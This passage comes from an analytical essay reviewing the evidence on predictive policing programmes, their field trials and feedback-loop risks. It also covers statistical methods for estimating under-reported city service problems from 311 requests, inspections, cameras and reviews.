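Chicago shut the model down in November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants for it. A police spokesman told the Daily Herald that the decision followed a review by RAND. *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a 2024 presentation by Hollywood, one of the RAND evaluators, calls Chicago's models "operationally unsuitable". Runs were months or years apart, and officers couldn't tell from a score why someone was in danger, so it gave them little help in choosing what to do.

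### Points for police contact in Los Angeles and Pasco County

The Los Angeles Police Department's Chronic Offender Program scored people with a points system that analysts could work out by hand. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (Los Angeles Police Commission, Office of the Inspector General, 2019) describes the original rules. Gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past handgun arrest and a violent crime on a person's record each added five points. Every "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point. Each police area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers, and officers could use the list to seek them out.

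This could have created a feedback loop, because contacts added points and points led to more contacts. Police staff said that only contacts related to a gun incident counted, although no document the inspectors received defined the term. But the points often mattered little in practice. Of the eight areas the inspectors visited, two did not use them, and five chose people based on informal suggestions from officers. Three areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crime.

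Most people on the lists had few or no contacts with police, who often reported being unable to find them. This suggests that the programme intruded less on the typical person than critics feared, but the database was too poor to show which recorded stops and arrests resulted from the programme.

KFI AM 640's *LAPD Chief to Outline New Data Policies* (2019) reports that the review also found the racial make-up of the lists comparable to that of people arrested for violent crimes. This comparison is also circular, because arrests helped put people on the lists, so any bias in arrests would affect both sides.

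The inspectors could not determine whether PredPol had reduced crime in Los Angeles, although a randomised trial there had reported a reduction. Overall, crime had fallen as police presence rose, but the results for separate areas and quarters were mixed. Much of the time recorded in the boxes came from cars that were out of service or just passing through. Police leaders responded that local areas had adapted the tools to their own needs, and promised better tracking.

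In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office scored people on their arrests and on how often deputies had suspected them of crimes, with lower scores for older people and older arrests. At least one in ten people on the list was a minor. Hollywood cites both a federally sponsored assessment, which found that people on the list faced little further police action on average, and Tampa Bay Times reports of intimidation and harassment. Both could be accurate, since deputies could have visited a few families repeatedly while the average stayed low. The sheriff's office later dropped the programme and, in a 2024 court settlement, admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.

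### Data from periods of unlawful policing

Arrest records are worse than incomplete if some of the arrests were illegal. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions that developed or used predictive tools while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing.

The evidence linking police misconduct to the software was much stronger in some places than in others. In Chicago, the researchers concluded that records from the period of misconduct went directly into the predictive system. In New Orleans, they found extensive evidence of misconduct and a very high risk that the software used the resulting data, but did not establish that it did. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the misconduct was well documented, but the authorities had disclosed too little about their software for anyone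 to assess the risk.

Even the Chicago case does not show how much the tainted records changed anyone's score. Someone with access to the model could find out by rerunning it without the suspect arrests. The inspector general found that the model ignored case outcomes, so an unlawful arrest could keep adding to a person's score after a court had thrown out the charge.

### What runs in 2026

None of these American systems still operates in its original form.

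| System | End | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles chronic-offender list | 2019 | A promised "precision policing" approach |
| Chicago risk scores | November 2019 | Warning visits continued without the scores |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | April 2020 | Other location-based strategies |
| PredPol (renamed Geolitica) elsewhere | By the end of 2023 | Customers offered SoundThinking's patrol software |

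Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* reported the end of the Los Angeles list. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. It already owned HunchLab, another predictive policing product. Some customers had lost interest in forecasts before Geolitica closed. San Ramon, California, chose Geolitica's cheapest package, which helped police manage patrols but did not include automated predictions.

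Risk terrain modelling, another alternative, combines crime records with land-use data to find features of a place that may attract crime. In Newark, New Jersey, it linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots, and local groups used the results to choose sites for housing and well-lit green spaces. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* argues that the method avoids much of the criticism of commercial tools because it is open. Outsiders can check the formula, but it still learns from recorded crime. The type of response may be a better safeguard than openness, since a street light in the wrong place does less harm than an unnecessary stop.

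American police now rarely use lists of people, according to Hollywood, who puts the lists' operational presence at "near zero". In the UK, by contrast, Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 11 police forces had used tools to predict who would commit crime, and 32 had used tools to predict where it would happen. Amnesty argued that these tools reinforce racial profiling and called for a ban. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect forces to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime, and defended hot-spot patrols as an effective deterrent.

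It is hard to tell which British crime-prediction tools are still in use. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* notes that police forces do not have to contribute to the government's public register of algorithms, which held records for only two police-force tools as of 2025. The paper also reports on a workshop of 30 people, half of them police. All four groups that assessed tools for predicting individuals' behaviour rated the risk unacceptable, while the three that assessed hot-spot mapping rated it a medium risk.

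### When unequal targeting is an error

The leaked files can show who would bear the burden of patrols, which matters even if the forecasts are accurate. But a neighbourhood can get twice as many predictions because it has twice as much crime or, like the hypothetical District A, because its residents report twice as much of it. We therefore need a measure of true crime to tell whether the forecasts are biased.

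Such a measure exists for a few outcomes. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, used Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot. They avoided predicting who would shoot someone because many shootings never lead to an arrest. They argue that shooting victims appear in the records consistently across demographic groups.

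Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17% were shot within 18 months. The predicted victims closely matched the actual victims in racial make-up, so the model did not exaggerate the average risk to Black men, even though they are overrepresented in police data. However, the model could produce a score for 78% of the Black men who were later shot, but for half or fewer of the victims in other groups. It could not score the rest because they had too little previous contact with police.

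Heller and colleagues recommend using such predictions to offer social services and warn against using them to direct law enforcement. Their check on bias would not work for crimes such as burglary, which many victims never report.

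## Field trials of predictive policing

The police forces in the leaked files decided when and how to use PredPol, so their records can't show what the software caused. A randomised trial can, because the places that get patrols or the maps that officers follow are chosen at random. R Street cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that were randomised, took place in the field and accounted for crime moving elsewhere. Many of the other favourable results are before-and-after comparisons. Atlanta tried PredPol in two police zones in 2013 and reported that crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones while rising in others, but it might have fallen without the software.

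### Los Angeles: the algorithm against analysts

Mohler and colleagues ran the best-known trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a crime analyst and the earthquake-style algorithm separately chose sets of 20 boxes, and a random number decided whose map went to the officers. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know that there were two kinds. Commanders left the tactics to them. The trial produced 510 usable days. (Police in Kent also took part, but only to compare the accuracy of forecasts that officers never received.)

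The researchers estimated that patrols of average length reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps. The figure for the analysts' maps was 3.5%. They did not get these numbers by comparing total crime on the two kinds of day. Instead, they fitted a line to each kind:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the number of crimes in division $j$ on day $i$, $X_{ij}$ is the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes, $\mu_j$ is the number of crimes expected with no such patrols, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random variation. The slope $\beta$ was −0.00098 on algorithm days, or about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol, and −0.00047 on analyst days. The slopes differ by 0.00051, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.00067, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

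Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, acknowledged that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so admitting this went against their commercial interest. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme ratings, nevertheless lists the difference as statistically significant.

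There is a further problem with the slopes, because chance assigned the maps but not the minutes. Officers went to the boxes when they weren't answering calls. A day with many crimes may have left them less time for this, which would make longer patrols look effective even if they did nothing. The trial's crime counts allow a simpler comparison that avoids the problem:

| Division | Crimes on analyst days | Crimes on algorithm days | Daily rates |
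|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 347 in 62 days | 346 in 62 days | 5.6 and 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 732 in 82 days | 611 in 70 days | 8.9 and 8.7 |
| Southwest | 986 in 117 days | 981 in 117 days | 8.4 and 8.4 |

If crime rates on algorithm days had matched those on analyst days, there would have been about 1,958 crimes on algorithm days. There were 1,938, which is 1% fewer, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The algorithm's patrols may have prevented no more crime than the analysts' patrols, or twice as much.

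The evidence on accuracy is stronger. In Southwest, where each map was scored on days when officers had the other one, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%. But the analysts' maps were a weak benchmark. Analysts tended to place boxes where crimes had occurred in the last few days, and the one in Southwest did no better than a map of the previous week's crimes would have. Between 8% and 19% of the boxes that the Los Angeles analysts chose had no crime at any point in the trial.

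*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* compared ten forecasting methods, including the earthquake-style model, on past violent crimes in Pittsburgh. A simple count of the previous 12 months' crimes was the most accurate for the top 3% of the city's area, which is about as much as a police force can patrol.

### What the Los Angeles arrests can show

In a paper with Valasik, Brantingham and Mohler also examined arrests during the trial. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ detectably between algorithm days and analyst days, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled.

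Brantingham and colleagues argued that the doubling reflected the higher crime in the algorithm's boxes. They proposed that predictive policing is fair if the same percentage of crimes leads to an arrest under both kinds of map. The algorithm did well by this test. Its boxes had 5.6 arrests per 100 recorded crimes in North Hollywood, compared with 7.0 in the analysts' boxes. The figures were 10.7 and 10.3 in Southwest, and 8.5 and 14.9 in Foothill.

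Arrests per recorded crime is a poor test of fairness, however, because the errors that critics worry about are in the count of recorded crimes. Suppose two boxes each have 100 crimes, and residents report 40 in the first and 20 in the second. The software ranks the first box higher, and officers make four arrests there and two in the second. Both boxes have ten arrests per 100 recorded crimes, so the test shows no unfairness, even though police made twice as many arrests in the first box for the same amount of crime. The ratio stays the same whenever arrests rise in proportion to recorded crime, whatever the reason more crime was recorded.

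The arrests also may not have been for the crimes officers were sent to the box to deter, because Brantingham and colleagues counted arrests for any offence. An officer sent to deter burglary could add to the total by arresting someone for drug possession.

The similar racial shares on algorithm and analyst days can't show whether the records are biased, because both maps came from the same records. Unequal reporting would skew both maps towards the same neighbourhoods, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The boxes also covered only 0.4% to 1.3% of each division at a time, so the maps probably had little effect on most arrests in a division. Arrests made up only 1.6% of the force's contacts with the public. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, although they thought it unlikely that these had risen while arrests stayed level.

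A feedback loop would have been almost impossible to detect. The software's 365 days of data included crimes recorded on analyst days, and the analysts could see what police had recorded on algorithm days, so any distortion from one kind of patrol would have affected both maps. Even at the end of the Southwest trial, officers had followed the software's map on only 117 of the 365 days in its data, whereas in ordinary use they would have followed it on all of them. The same places would also get patrols repeatedly, since 62% of the algorithm's boxes in Southwest were still on the map 30 days later.

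### Whether people correct for reporting

An analyst could in principle beat the software by allowing for neighbourhoods where few victims call the police. De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, registered an experiment to test whether police officers make this correction. They planned to recruit 200 to 400 officers from Colombia's national police.

In this registered experiment, each officer sees two imaginary neighbourhoods, with the number of reported crimes and the reporting rate for each, and earns money for patrolling the one with more crime. Officers can work out which one that is by dividing reported crimes by the reporting rate. Some officers also get advice from an algorithm that makes this correction, and others get advice from one that does not. In one version, patrolling a city raises the reporting rate of the next neighbourhood drawn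 from it by 15 percentage points, to imitate a feedback loop. The registry entry, last updated in September 2025, has no results.

### Shreveport, Pittsburgh and Philadelphia

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, randomly assigned three districts to use maps of 400-foot squares where a model predicted property crime in the next month. Three matched districts used maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for special patrols. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) found that using the predictive maps had no detectable effect on crime.

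The trial covered only six districts, so it could have missed a real benefit. The police also carried out the plan unevenly, and the monthly hours spent on it fell by more than 60%. In the first four months, when effort was highest, two districts under the same command had 35% fewer property crimes than their comparison districts. RAND could not tell whether the officers' tactics or the extra hours had caused the difference.

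Shreveport's model was more at risk of feedback than Los Angeles's. It used juvenile arrests and calls about disorder to predict property crime, and officers in one of the three districts looked for truants to stop. Any arrests that followed could have raised the forecast for the same squares.

Pittsburgh's trial compared extra patrols with ordinary policing. Researchers split each of the city's six police zones in half and alternated the extra patrols between the halves every week for a year, starting in November 2017. At any time, officers had 36 squares to visit, covering 0.5% of the city. The squares with extra patrols had 24 (25.3%) fewer serious violent crimes than the comparison squares.

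That percentage implies about 71 crimes compared with 95. If the crimes were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The researchers reported much stronger statistical significance from a model that used the number of patrols each square received. As in Los Angeles, that number was not random, although the researchers found no sign that officers had favoured squares with more or less crime.

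Advanced forecasting contributed little to the benefit. The researchers picked half of the squares by counting the past year's violent crimes, and these chronic hot spots accounted for 19 of the 24 crimes prevented. They used a neural network to pick the other half, targeting temporary flare-ups. The network's squares covered five times as much of the city over the year, so it may be more useful for spreading patrols across the city than for preventing the most crime.

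Officers made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols or in the half-hour after them. Two were for minor drug offences, and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. The force's policy was to talk to residents and avoid aggressive enforcement, whereas in Los Angeles individual officers chose their own tactics. Patrols that lead to so few arrests could hardly start a feedback loop through arrest data. The researchers also chose to forecast serious violence partly because whether it gets recorded depends less on police being present.

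*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to a control group or to one of three responses to the software's forecasts. One response was only to make officers aware of the predicted areas. This design can help a force decide what to do with a forecast, but it does not test whether the forecast identifies the right places.

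### Boxes that officers stopped receiving

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found a natural experiment in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. PredPol based its daytime boxes there on five types of incident until 20 November 2019, when two kinds of burglary were added. Officers then received boxes based on the longer list, but the software kept generating boxes from the old list in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers received with similar boxes they would have received under the old list.

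Sending a box to officers reduced recorded serious crime there by 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, about 30% of the average of 9.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.8 fewer incidents to almost no change. Jabri also found that crime fell across the box and the eight surrounding it combined, so it does not seem to have moved into those boxes.

The Oakland and Baltimore simulations assumed that patrols add to recorded crime. The Pittsburgh trial and Jabri's estimates both suggest that patrols instead reduce recorded serious crime, as developers who stress deterrence would expect. But Jabri also found 0.6 more calls about gunshots per 1,000 boxes, and the software uses these calls in its forecasts. Officers may have heard the shots themselves, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby. Recorded traffic incidents rose by 0.8, but this result was only marginally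 significant. The software did not use traffic incidents here, but a system that did could send officers back to wherever they had made the most stops.

The effects on arrests differed by race. For serious violence, arrests of white people in the boxes fell by about 80%, while arrests of Black people fell by 8%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. This difference was clearer when Jabri included the surrounding boxes ($p = 0.019$) than in the boxes alone ($p = 0.085$). Black people were also disproportionately likely to be arrested in traffic incidents ($p = 0.047$), but arrests for serious property crime did not differ clearly by race.

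This evidence is only suggestive. Even without the patrols, there was less than one arrest of a white person for serious violence per 1,000 boxes, so a few cases could change the percentages a lot. Jabri had no data on where officers went, and relied on a police official's account that the timing of the change was random. Still, the results are compatible with those from Los Angeles. That trial compared two maps that both sent officers to boxes, so if being in a box affects whom officers arrest, the effect could have been present with both maps.

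### A trial that could detect feedback

A police force could begin by repeating Jabri's natural experiment as a randomized one. If the software withheld a random tenth of its predicted boxes, the force could measure how patrols affect the records, which had to be assumed in the simulations. But the experiment would not show what happens as these effects build up.

A trial could compare two versions of the software. One would learn from all recorded incidents, while the other would give less weight to incidents that officers discovered in places they visited more often, as Ensign and colleagues proposed. The trial needs separate areas, each with its own officers and database, so that records from one area cannot affect forecasts in another. Each area would be assigned a version at random. Both versions would start from the same kind of records and have the same number of patrol hours. Vehicle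 and officer tracking would show where the patrols went.

The assignment would have to last at least two years, because software that uses the past 365 days of records would still be using some from before the trial until the end of the first year. Mohler and colleagues suggested assigning maps by the week in future trials, which would help separate the immediate effects of patrols but would still mix the records.

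The main outcome should be crime as measured by a victim survey, because police records alone can't separate the true number of crimes, $N$, from the chance $p$ that each one is recorded. Deterrence lowers $N$ and extra detection raises $p$, so the two effects can cancel out in the number of recorded crimes. A survey estimates $N$ separately. If a feedback loop is forming, $p$ will rise in the most heavily patrolled places, and the software will send still more patrols there without a matching rise in $N$.

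Patrol experiments have already used outcomes from outside police records. *Can Policing Increase Participation?* (Naftel, 2025) reports a field experiment that randomised both police presence and tactics to study voter turnout. A victim survey would cost far more. Suppose a trial compared two versions of the software across 40 areas, with half using each version, and interviewers visited 1,000 households per area. At the American rate of 12 burglaries or trespasses a year per 1,000 households, there would be about 240 incidents to analyse for each version. The trial could then reliably detect only a difference of about 25% or more, and other differences between the areas would raise that threshold.

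For drug crime, which victim surveys miss, the trial would instead need repeated local surveys of drug use and dealing.

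## Estimating unreported problems in city service requests

A city can check a pothole complaint by sending someone to look at the road, which is much easier than finding out about a burglary that nobody reported. Researchers have therefore made more progress in measuring city service problems that residents don't report than in measuring unreported crime.

More than a hundred North American cities take non-emergency complaints through 311 systems, and New York's receives over three million a year. Much of what city workers do depends on these requests. New York's parks department gives priority to street-tree problems that callers describe as hazardous, that several people have reported, or that someone reported early. An inspector then scores the risk, and the department uses the score to help decide whether and when to send a crew.

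A street with no requests may have no problems, or its residents may not have called. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, suggest that people who are used to rats in their building may be less likely to complain about them, and that others doubt the city will respond. Technology also affects how many requests people make. After Boston relaunched its 311 app in 2015, requests from Jamaica Plain, a young and well-educated neighbourhood, rose by 234.5%, compared with 82.3% across the city, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems*. The neighbourhood's problems are unlikely to have more than tripled, but a model trained only on requests would have estimated that they had.

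### Complaints compared with measured streets

Inspectors in Kansas City, Missouri, score the city's streets from 0 to 100, where 100 is a newly paved road. Kontokosta and Hong used the scores of almost 30,000 stretches of street to work out how many complaints each neighbourhood should have made. They divided the city into squares 500 metres across and calculated the expected number of street complaints in square $k$ as

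$$E_k = u \times \frac{100 - S_k}{100} \times L_k \times H_k$$

Here $S_k$ is the average street score, $L_k$ the length of the streets, $H_k$ the number of land parcels, and $u$ the citywide average number of complaints per mile per parcel. The researchers then divided the actual number of complaints from 2014 to 2017 by the expected number and classified a square as under-reporting if the ratio was below 1.

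By this measure, residents under-reported problems in 407 squares and over-reported them in 583. The under-reporting squares were 34% white, with a median income of about $36,000, while the over-reporting squares were 80% white, with a median income of about $77,000. Complaints about run-down property made up a larger share of requests in poorer neighbourhoods, so a correction based on potholes could be wrong for other problems.

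The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The formula assumes that a street with a score of 40 should draw twice as many complaints as one with a score of 70, which nobody has tested. It also counts parcels instead of households, and the under-reporting squares had about 23 vacant parcels on average, compared with 5 in the others. The street scores date from 2018, after the complaints were made. If the city had already repaired the streets people complained about, those streets would have had good scores, and their residents would look like over-reporters.

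The pothole records give a simpler picture. In 2017 the median repair took four days in both kinds of neighbourhood, so the city seems to have answered calls equally quickly. But it fixed an average of 2.4 potholes per square in the under-reporting areas and 2.9 in the others. Kontokosta and Hong calculated how the same total number of repairs would be spread under three rules:

| Neighbourhoods by income | By complaints | By street scores | By adjusted complaints |
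|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 413 | 543 | 626 |
| Second quarter | 453 | 425 | 395 |
| Third quarter | 397 | 378 | 323 |
| Richest quarter | 401 | 319 | 320 |

The last rule multiplies a neighbourhood's pothole complaints by its ratio of expected to actual street complaints. This moves many repairs to the poorest neighbourhoods, but it depends on the street survey more than it appears to. If potholes are the same share of street complaints everywhere, the actual complaints cancel out, leaving only the number expected from the survey. The complaints then add only information about where potholes have become more common since the survey. A city that can't afford to survey its streets can't use this correction.

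### Estimating reporting rates from repeat reports

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg found a way to estimate reporting rates from the requests alone. Their method uses the second and later reports of the same problem, which analysts often delete as duplicates.

Suppose a branch falls on a street, and passers-by report it independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day. The reports then follow a Poisson process, and the average wait for the first one is $1/\lambda$ days. The city can't measure this wait because it doesn't know when the branch fell. But after the first report, the city knows that the branch is there, and further reports keep arriving at the same rate. In a Poisson process, the number of reports in one period doesn't depend on what happened before it. The city can therefore estimate the rate by counting repeat reports and dividing by the time it spent counting:

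$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i (e_i - s_i)}$$

For incident $i$, $M_i$ is the number of repeat reports, $s_i$ is the time of the first report, and $e_i$ is when counting stops. The formula doesn't need the true number of incidents.

In an invented example, two districts each have 40 reported incidents, and the city follows each district's incidents for a combined 400 days. District A has 40 repeat reports and district B has 10, so the reporting rates are 0.1 and 0.025 reports per incident per day. The average time before a problem is first reported is therefore 10 days in A and 40 days in B. The count excludes first reports because every incident in the database has one, however rarely people in the district call. Including them would raise the rates to 0.2 and 0.125 and shrink the difference between the districts from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.6.

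Liu and colleagues proved that the decision to stop counting reports may depend on reports that have already arrived, so it doesn't matter if inspectors come sooner when more people call. It can't depend on future reports, because an analyst who always stopped just before the second report would get a rate of zero everywhere. The researchers stopped counting at the first inspection or repair, or after 100 days if neither had happened.

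The method can also estimate the number of unreported problems if we know how long problems last. If every problem in the two districts lasts 20 days, the probability that someone reports it is $1 - e^{-20\lambda}$, or 86% in A and 39% in B. Each district had 40 reported incidents, so A had about 46 in total and B about 102. In practice, it's hard to know how long unreported problems last, and Liu and colleagues estimated delays instead of totals.

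The method works best for problems in public places, where strangers come across them separately. It doesn't suit bed bugs in a flat, because the people who might report them probably talk to each other. The agency must also record which reports refer to the same problem. New York's parks department did this only for requests it had inspected, 63% of the total.

The analyst may also overestimate the reporting rate. Potholes on busy corners are more likely than those in quiet lanes to get a first report and enter the data. Unless the analyst can separate the two kinds, the estimate will mostly reflect potholes on busy corners.

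### New York and Chicago

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. They used a regression to compare similar problems in different boroughs:

| Problem | Average delay in Manhattan | Average delay in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
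| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People reported dangerous problems much sooner than other problems, but Queens residents took about twice as long as Manhattan residents to report each kind. Between smaller areas, reporting times differed by up to a factor of three. Income and race were associated with much smaller differences. Reporting rates were about 6% higher in areas one standard deviation above average in their share of white residents, and 5% higher in areas one standard deviation above average in income. A correction based on income or race alone would miss most of the variation.

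The true delays may be longer than those in the table. To fit the data, the model puts 66% of incidents in a group that can never get a second report, such as requests to prune a tree for building work. The delays in the table describe only the other 34%. If some of the 66% are ordinary problems that few people notice, leaving them out makes reporting look faster than it is.

The researchers checked their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on a normal day. Because most of the damage happened at roughly the same time, the researchers knew how long people took to report it. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For single incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method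 can therefore help a city decide which areas to inspect more often, but it is poor at estimating how long damage to a particular tree has gone unreported.

In Chicago, the researchers used 949,352 requests about streets, lights, water and sewers from 2019 to 2022. People reported open fire hydrants fastest, and dense areas again reported problems faster than others. But the association with income reversed, with reporting about 5% slower where income was one standard deviation higher. Reporting was also slower where a larger share of residents had degrees. Using New York's correction in another city could therefore make that city's errors worse.

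### Learning from neighbouring areas

Flooded streets may drain before anyone makes a second report. In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, Agostini, Pierson and Garg used the fact that floods tend to affect neighbouring areas together. If an area has no reports but residents report flooding in every area around it, it probably flooded too.

They tested this on reports of street flooding after Hurricane Ida hit New York in 2021. Their model treats each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, as either flooded or dry. From the Ida reports, they estimated that replacing a dry neighbour with a flooded one multiplies the odds that a tract flooded by about 1.8. The model also estimates each tract's reporting rate from its demographics, and these rates ranged from about 10% to 90%.

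The more reliably residents report a problem, the more a lack of reports lowers the chance that it occurred. Suppose we estimate from neighbouring tracts that a tract had a 50% chance of flooding, but nobody there reports a flood. If residents report 80% of floods, the chance falls to 17%. If they report only 20%, it falls to 44%, and the tract may still be worth an inspection.

Agostini and colleagues fitted the model to reports from about the first four hours of the storm and predicted which tracts would report flooding later. The model ranked a tract with a later report above one without 68% of the time, compared with 63% and 65% for two simpler spatial methods. However, a version that assumed the same reporting rate in every tract did just as well. The test is circular validation, so it can't show whether the demographic adjustment finds more floods.

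The adjustment did change who would get help. Among the 100 tracts with no reports that the researchers picked as most likely to have flooded, it brought the shares of non-white residents and residents without a high-school degree closer to their shares of the population. That is fairer if floods affect everyone equally, but low-lying neighbourhoods may need more than their share of help. The model also estimated faster reporting where more people owned their homes, while Liu and colleagues found that people reported tree problems faster where more residents rented. This is another reason to estimate reporting separately for each kind of problem.

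Qin et al. (2026) also separate true floods from observed ones, using data on individual street segments in Pittsburgh and New York.

### Adding routine inspections

Inspections can supply the missing information, provided the inspection sites weren't chosen based on complaints. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million New York complaints of 139 types with about a million inspection ratings covering streets, parks, rats, food businesses and consumer complaints.

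The researchers removed inspections made in response to complaints. The rat data didn't include the reason for each visit, so they kept only the visits made when inspectors had checked many other buildings in the same tract that week, which suggested a scheduled block-by-block search. They then trained a neural network to predict a tract's rating from its location and the type of problem, and to predict complaints from the rating and the tract's demographics.

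Predictions from complaints alone had a correlation of 0.10 with later inspection ratings, and adding inspections raised it to 0.53. Most of this improvement came from the inspections themselves, since complaints were almost useless for predicting ratings in four of the five problem types. For rats, the fifth type, complaints helped when inspections were scarce.

Even the result for rats may not apply in other cities. Balachandar and colleagues note that *A Cautionary Tail* (Casey, Wilson and Yokum, 2018) found that complaints did not accurately predict rat inspection results in Washington, D.C. The other 134 types of complaint in New York had no ratings, so the model relied on the assumption that people report them much as they report the five types with ratings. To test that assumption, an agency would need to inspect some places without waiting for complaints.

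### What cameras can and can't find

Cameras can detect problems that nobody has reported. In Jamaica Plain, a vehicle from the company Cyvl found 4,856 road defects using cameras and laser scanning. Data-Smart City Solutions compared these with 311 reports, and only 79 of 1,000 sampled reports were within 50 metres of a defect.

The reports covered 14 years, while the scan recorded the streets at one moment, and the city had presumably fixed many of the reported problems by then. Cracks also made up 64% of the detected defects, and residents rarely report them. The 92% figure therefore doesn't measure how often residents or cameras were wrong. The scan would be useful for planning road maintenance, but it can't detect potholes that open after it was taken.

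Floods are harder to detect because they are brief. Dashboard cameras on ordinary vehicles could pass a street many times, but few reliable labels exist for training software to recognise floods in their images. In *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection*, Franchi, Garg and colleagues (2025) instead propose classifying the images with a general model that has had no special training on floods, then applying a statistical model to its classifications.

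The first step can produce many mistakes. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) tested Llama 3.2, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2024, on 13,393 images. Without extra training, the model missed about a quarter of the floods. After training on similar images, it made five mistakes on 1,821 images.

Those tests contained more than twice as many flooded scenes as dry ones, whereas most street images show no flood. The untrained model mistook roughly 4% of dry scenes for floods. If one image in 1,000 showed a flood, the model would raise about 40 false alarms for every image of a real flood. Training would help, but a city should test the trained model on its own street images, including dark and rainy ones. Street cameras can't detect flooded basements, and dashboard cameras also miss streets where few of the vehicles carrying them drive.

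### Restaurant reviews and hygiene inspections

Health departments could also look for complaints in online reviews, where diners mention dirty tables and food poisoning. *Where Not to Eat?* (Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2013) used Yelp reviews of Seattle restaurants to distinguish severe hygiene offenders from restaurants with no violations, with about 82% accuracy.

In *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, Altenburger and Ho (2019) reanalysed an earlier study's data and found that its result depended on which inspections the test included. That study used only 612 of roughly 13,000 inspections, all with very good or very bad scores. A health department must also rank all the restaurants in between, which are harder to tell apart.

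The test also had a far larger share of bad restaurants than a real city does. Suppose 50 of a city's 1,000 restaurants are severe offenders, and a model correctly classifies 82% of the offenders and 82% of the rest. It would flag 41 offenders and 171 other restaurants, so only about one flagged restaurant in five would be an offender. When Altenburger and Ho used all the inspections, reviews predicted scores less well than a restaurant's own inspection history, and adding reviews to what the department already knew did not significantly improve predictions.

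Reviews can also bring customers' prejudices into public enforcement. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* (2019), Altenburger and Ho found that using reviews to target inspections could disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. They tried a correction that includes a restaurant's ethnicity when fitting the model, then averages over ethnicity when making predictions. This works poorly when the groups' reviews are very different. If only Asian restaurants have reviews that mention dim sum, for example, the model has no other restaurants to compare them with. Leaving ethnicity out of the model doesn't solve the problem either, as with race in predictive policing.

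### Did any city change its allocation?

New York's parks department, which employed one of the researchers behind the repeat-report study, came closest. Liu and colleagues wrote that it was "actively considering" three changes: prioritizing problems that had probably gone unreported longest, sending more staff to areas with slow reporting, and inspecting those areas without waiting for complaints. They reported no results from these changes. The storm test gives little support to the first change, because the method predicts delays poorly for single incidents.

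Faster reporting would solve only part of the problem. For the most dangerous tree problems, the typical time from occurrence to repair, including waits for inspectors and crews, was about two days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported such problems quickly but the city was slow to fix them.

Data from Boston also suggest that complaints explain only some of the inequality in sidewalk repairs. *Where the Sidewalk Ends* (de Benedictis-Kessner, 2023) compared the city's 2012 and 2015 measurements of about 24,500 stretches of sidewalk. On a 100-point scale, sidewalks improved by an average of 1.6 points in whiter areas and got worse by 0.9 points elsewhere. Sidewalks in whiter areas improved even where nobody had requested repairs, but those in less white areas caught up only where there had been at least three requests. The differences were small, and race and requests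 together explained less than 1% of the variation between streets.

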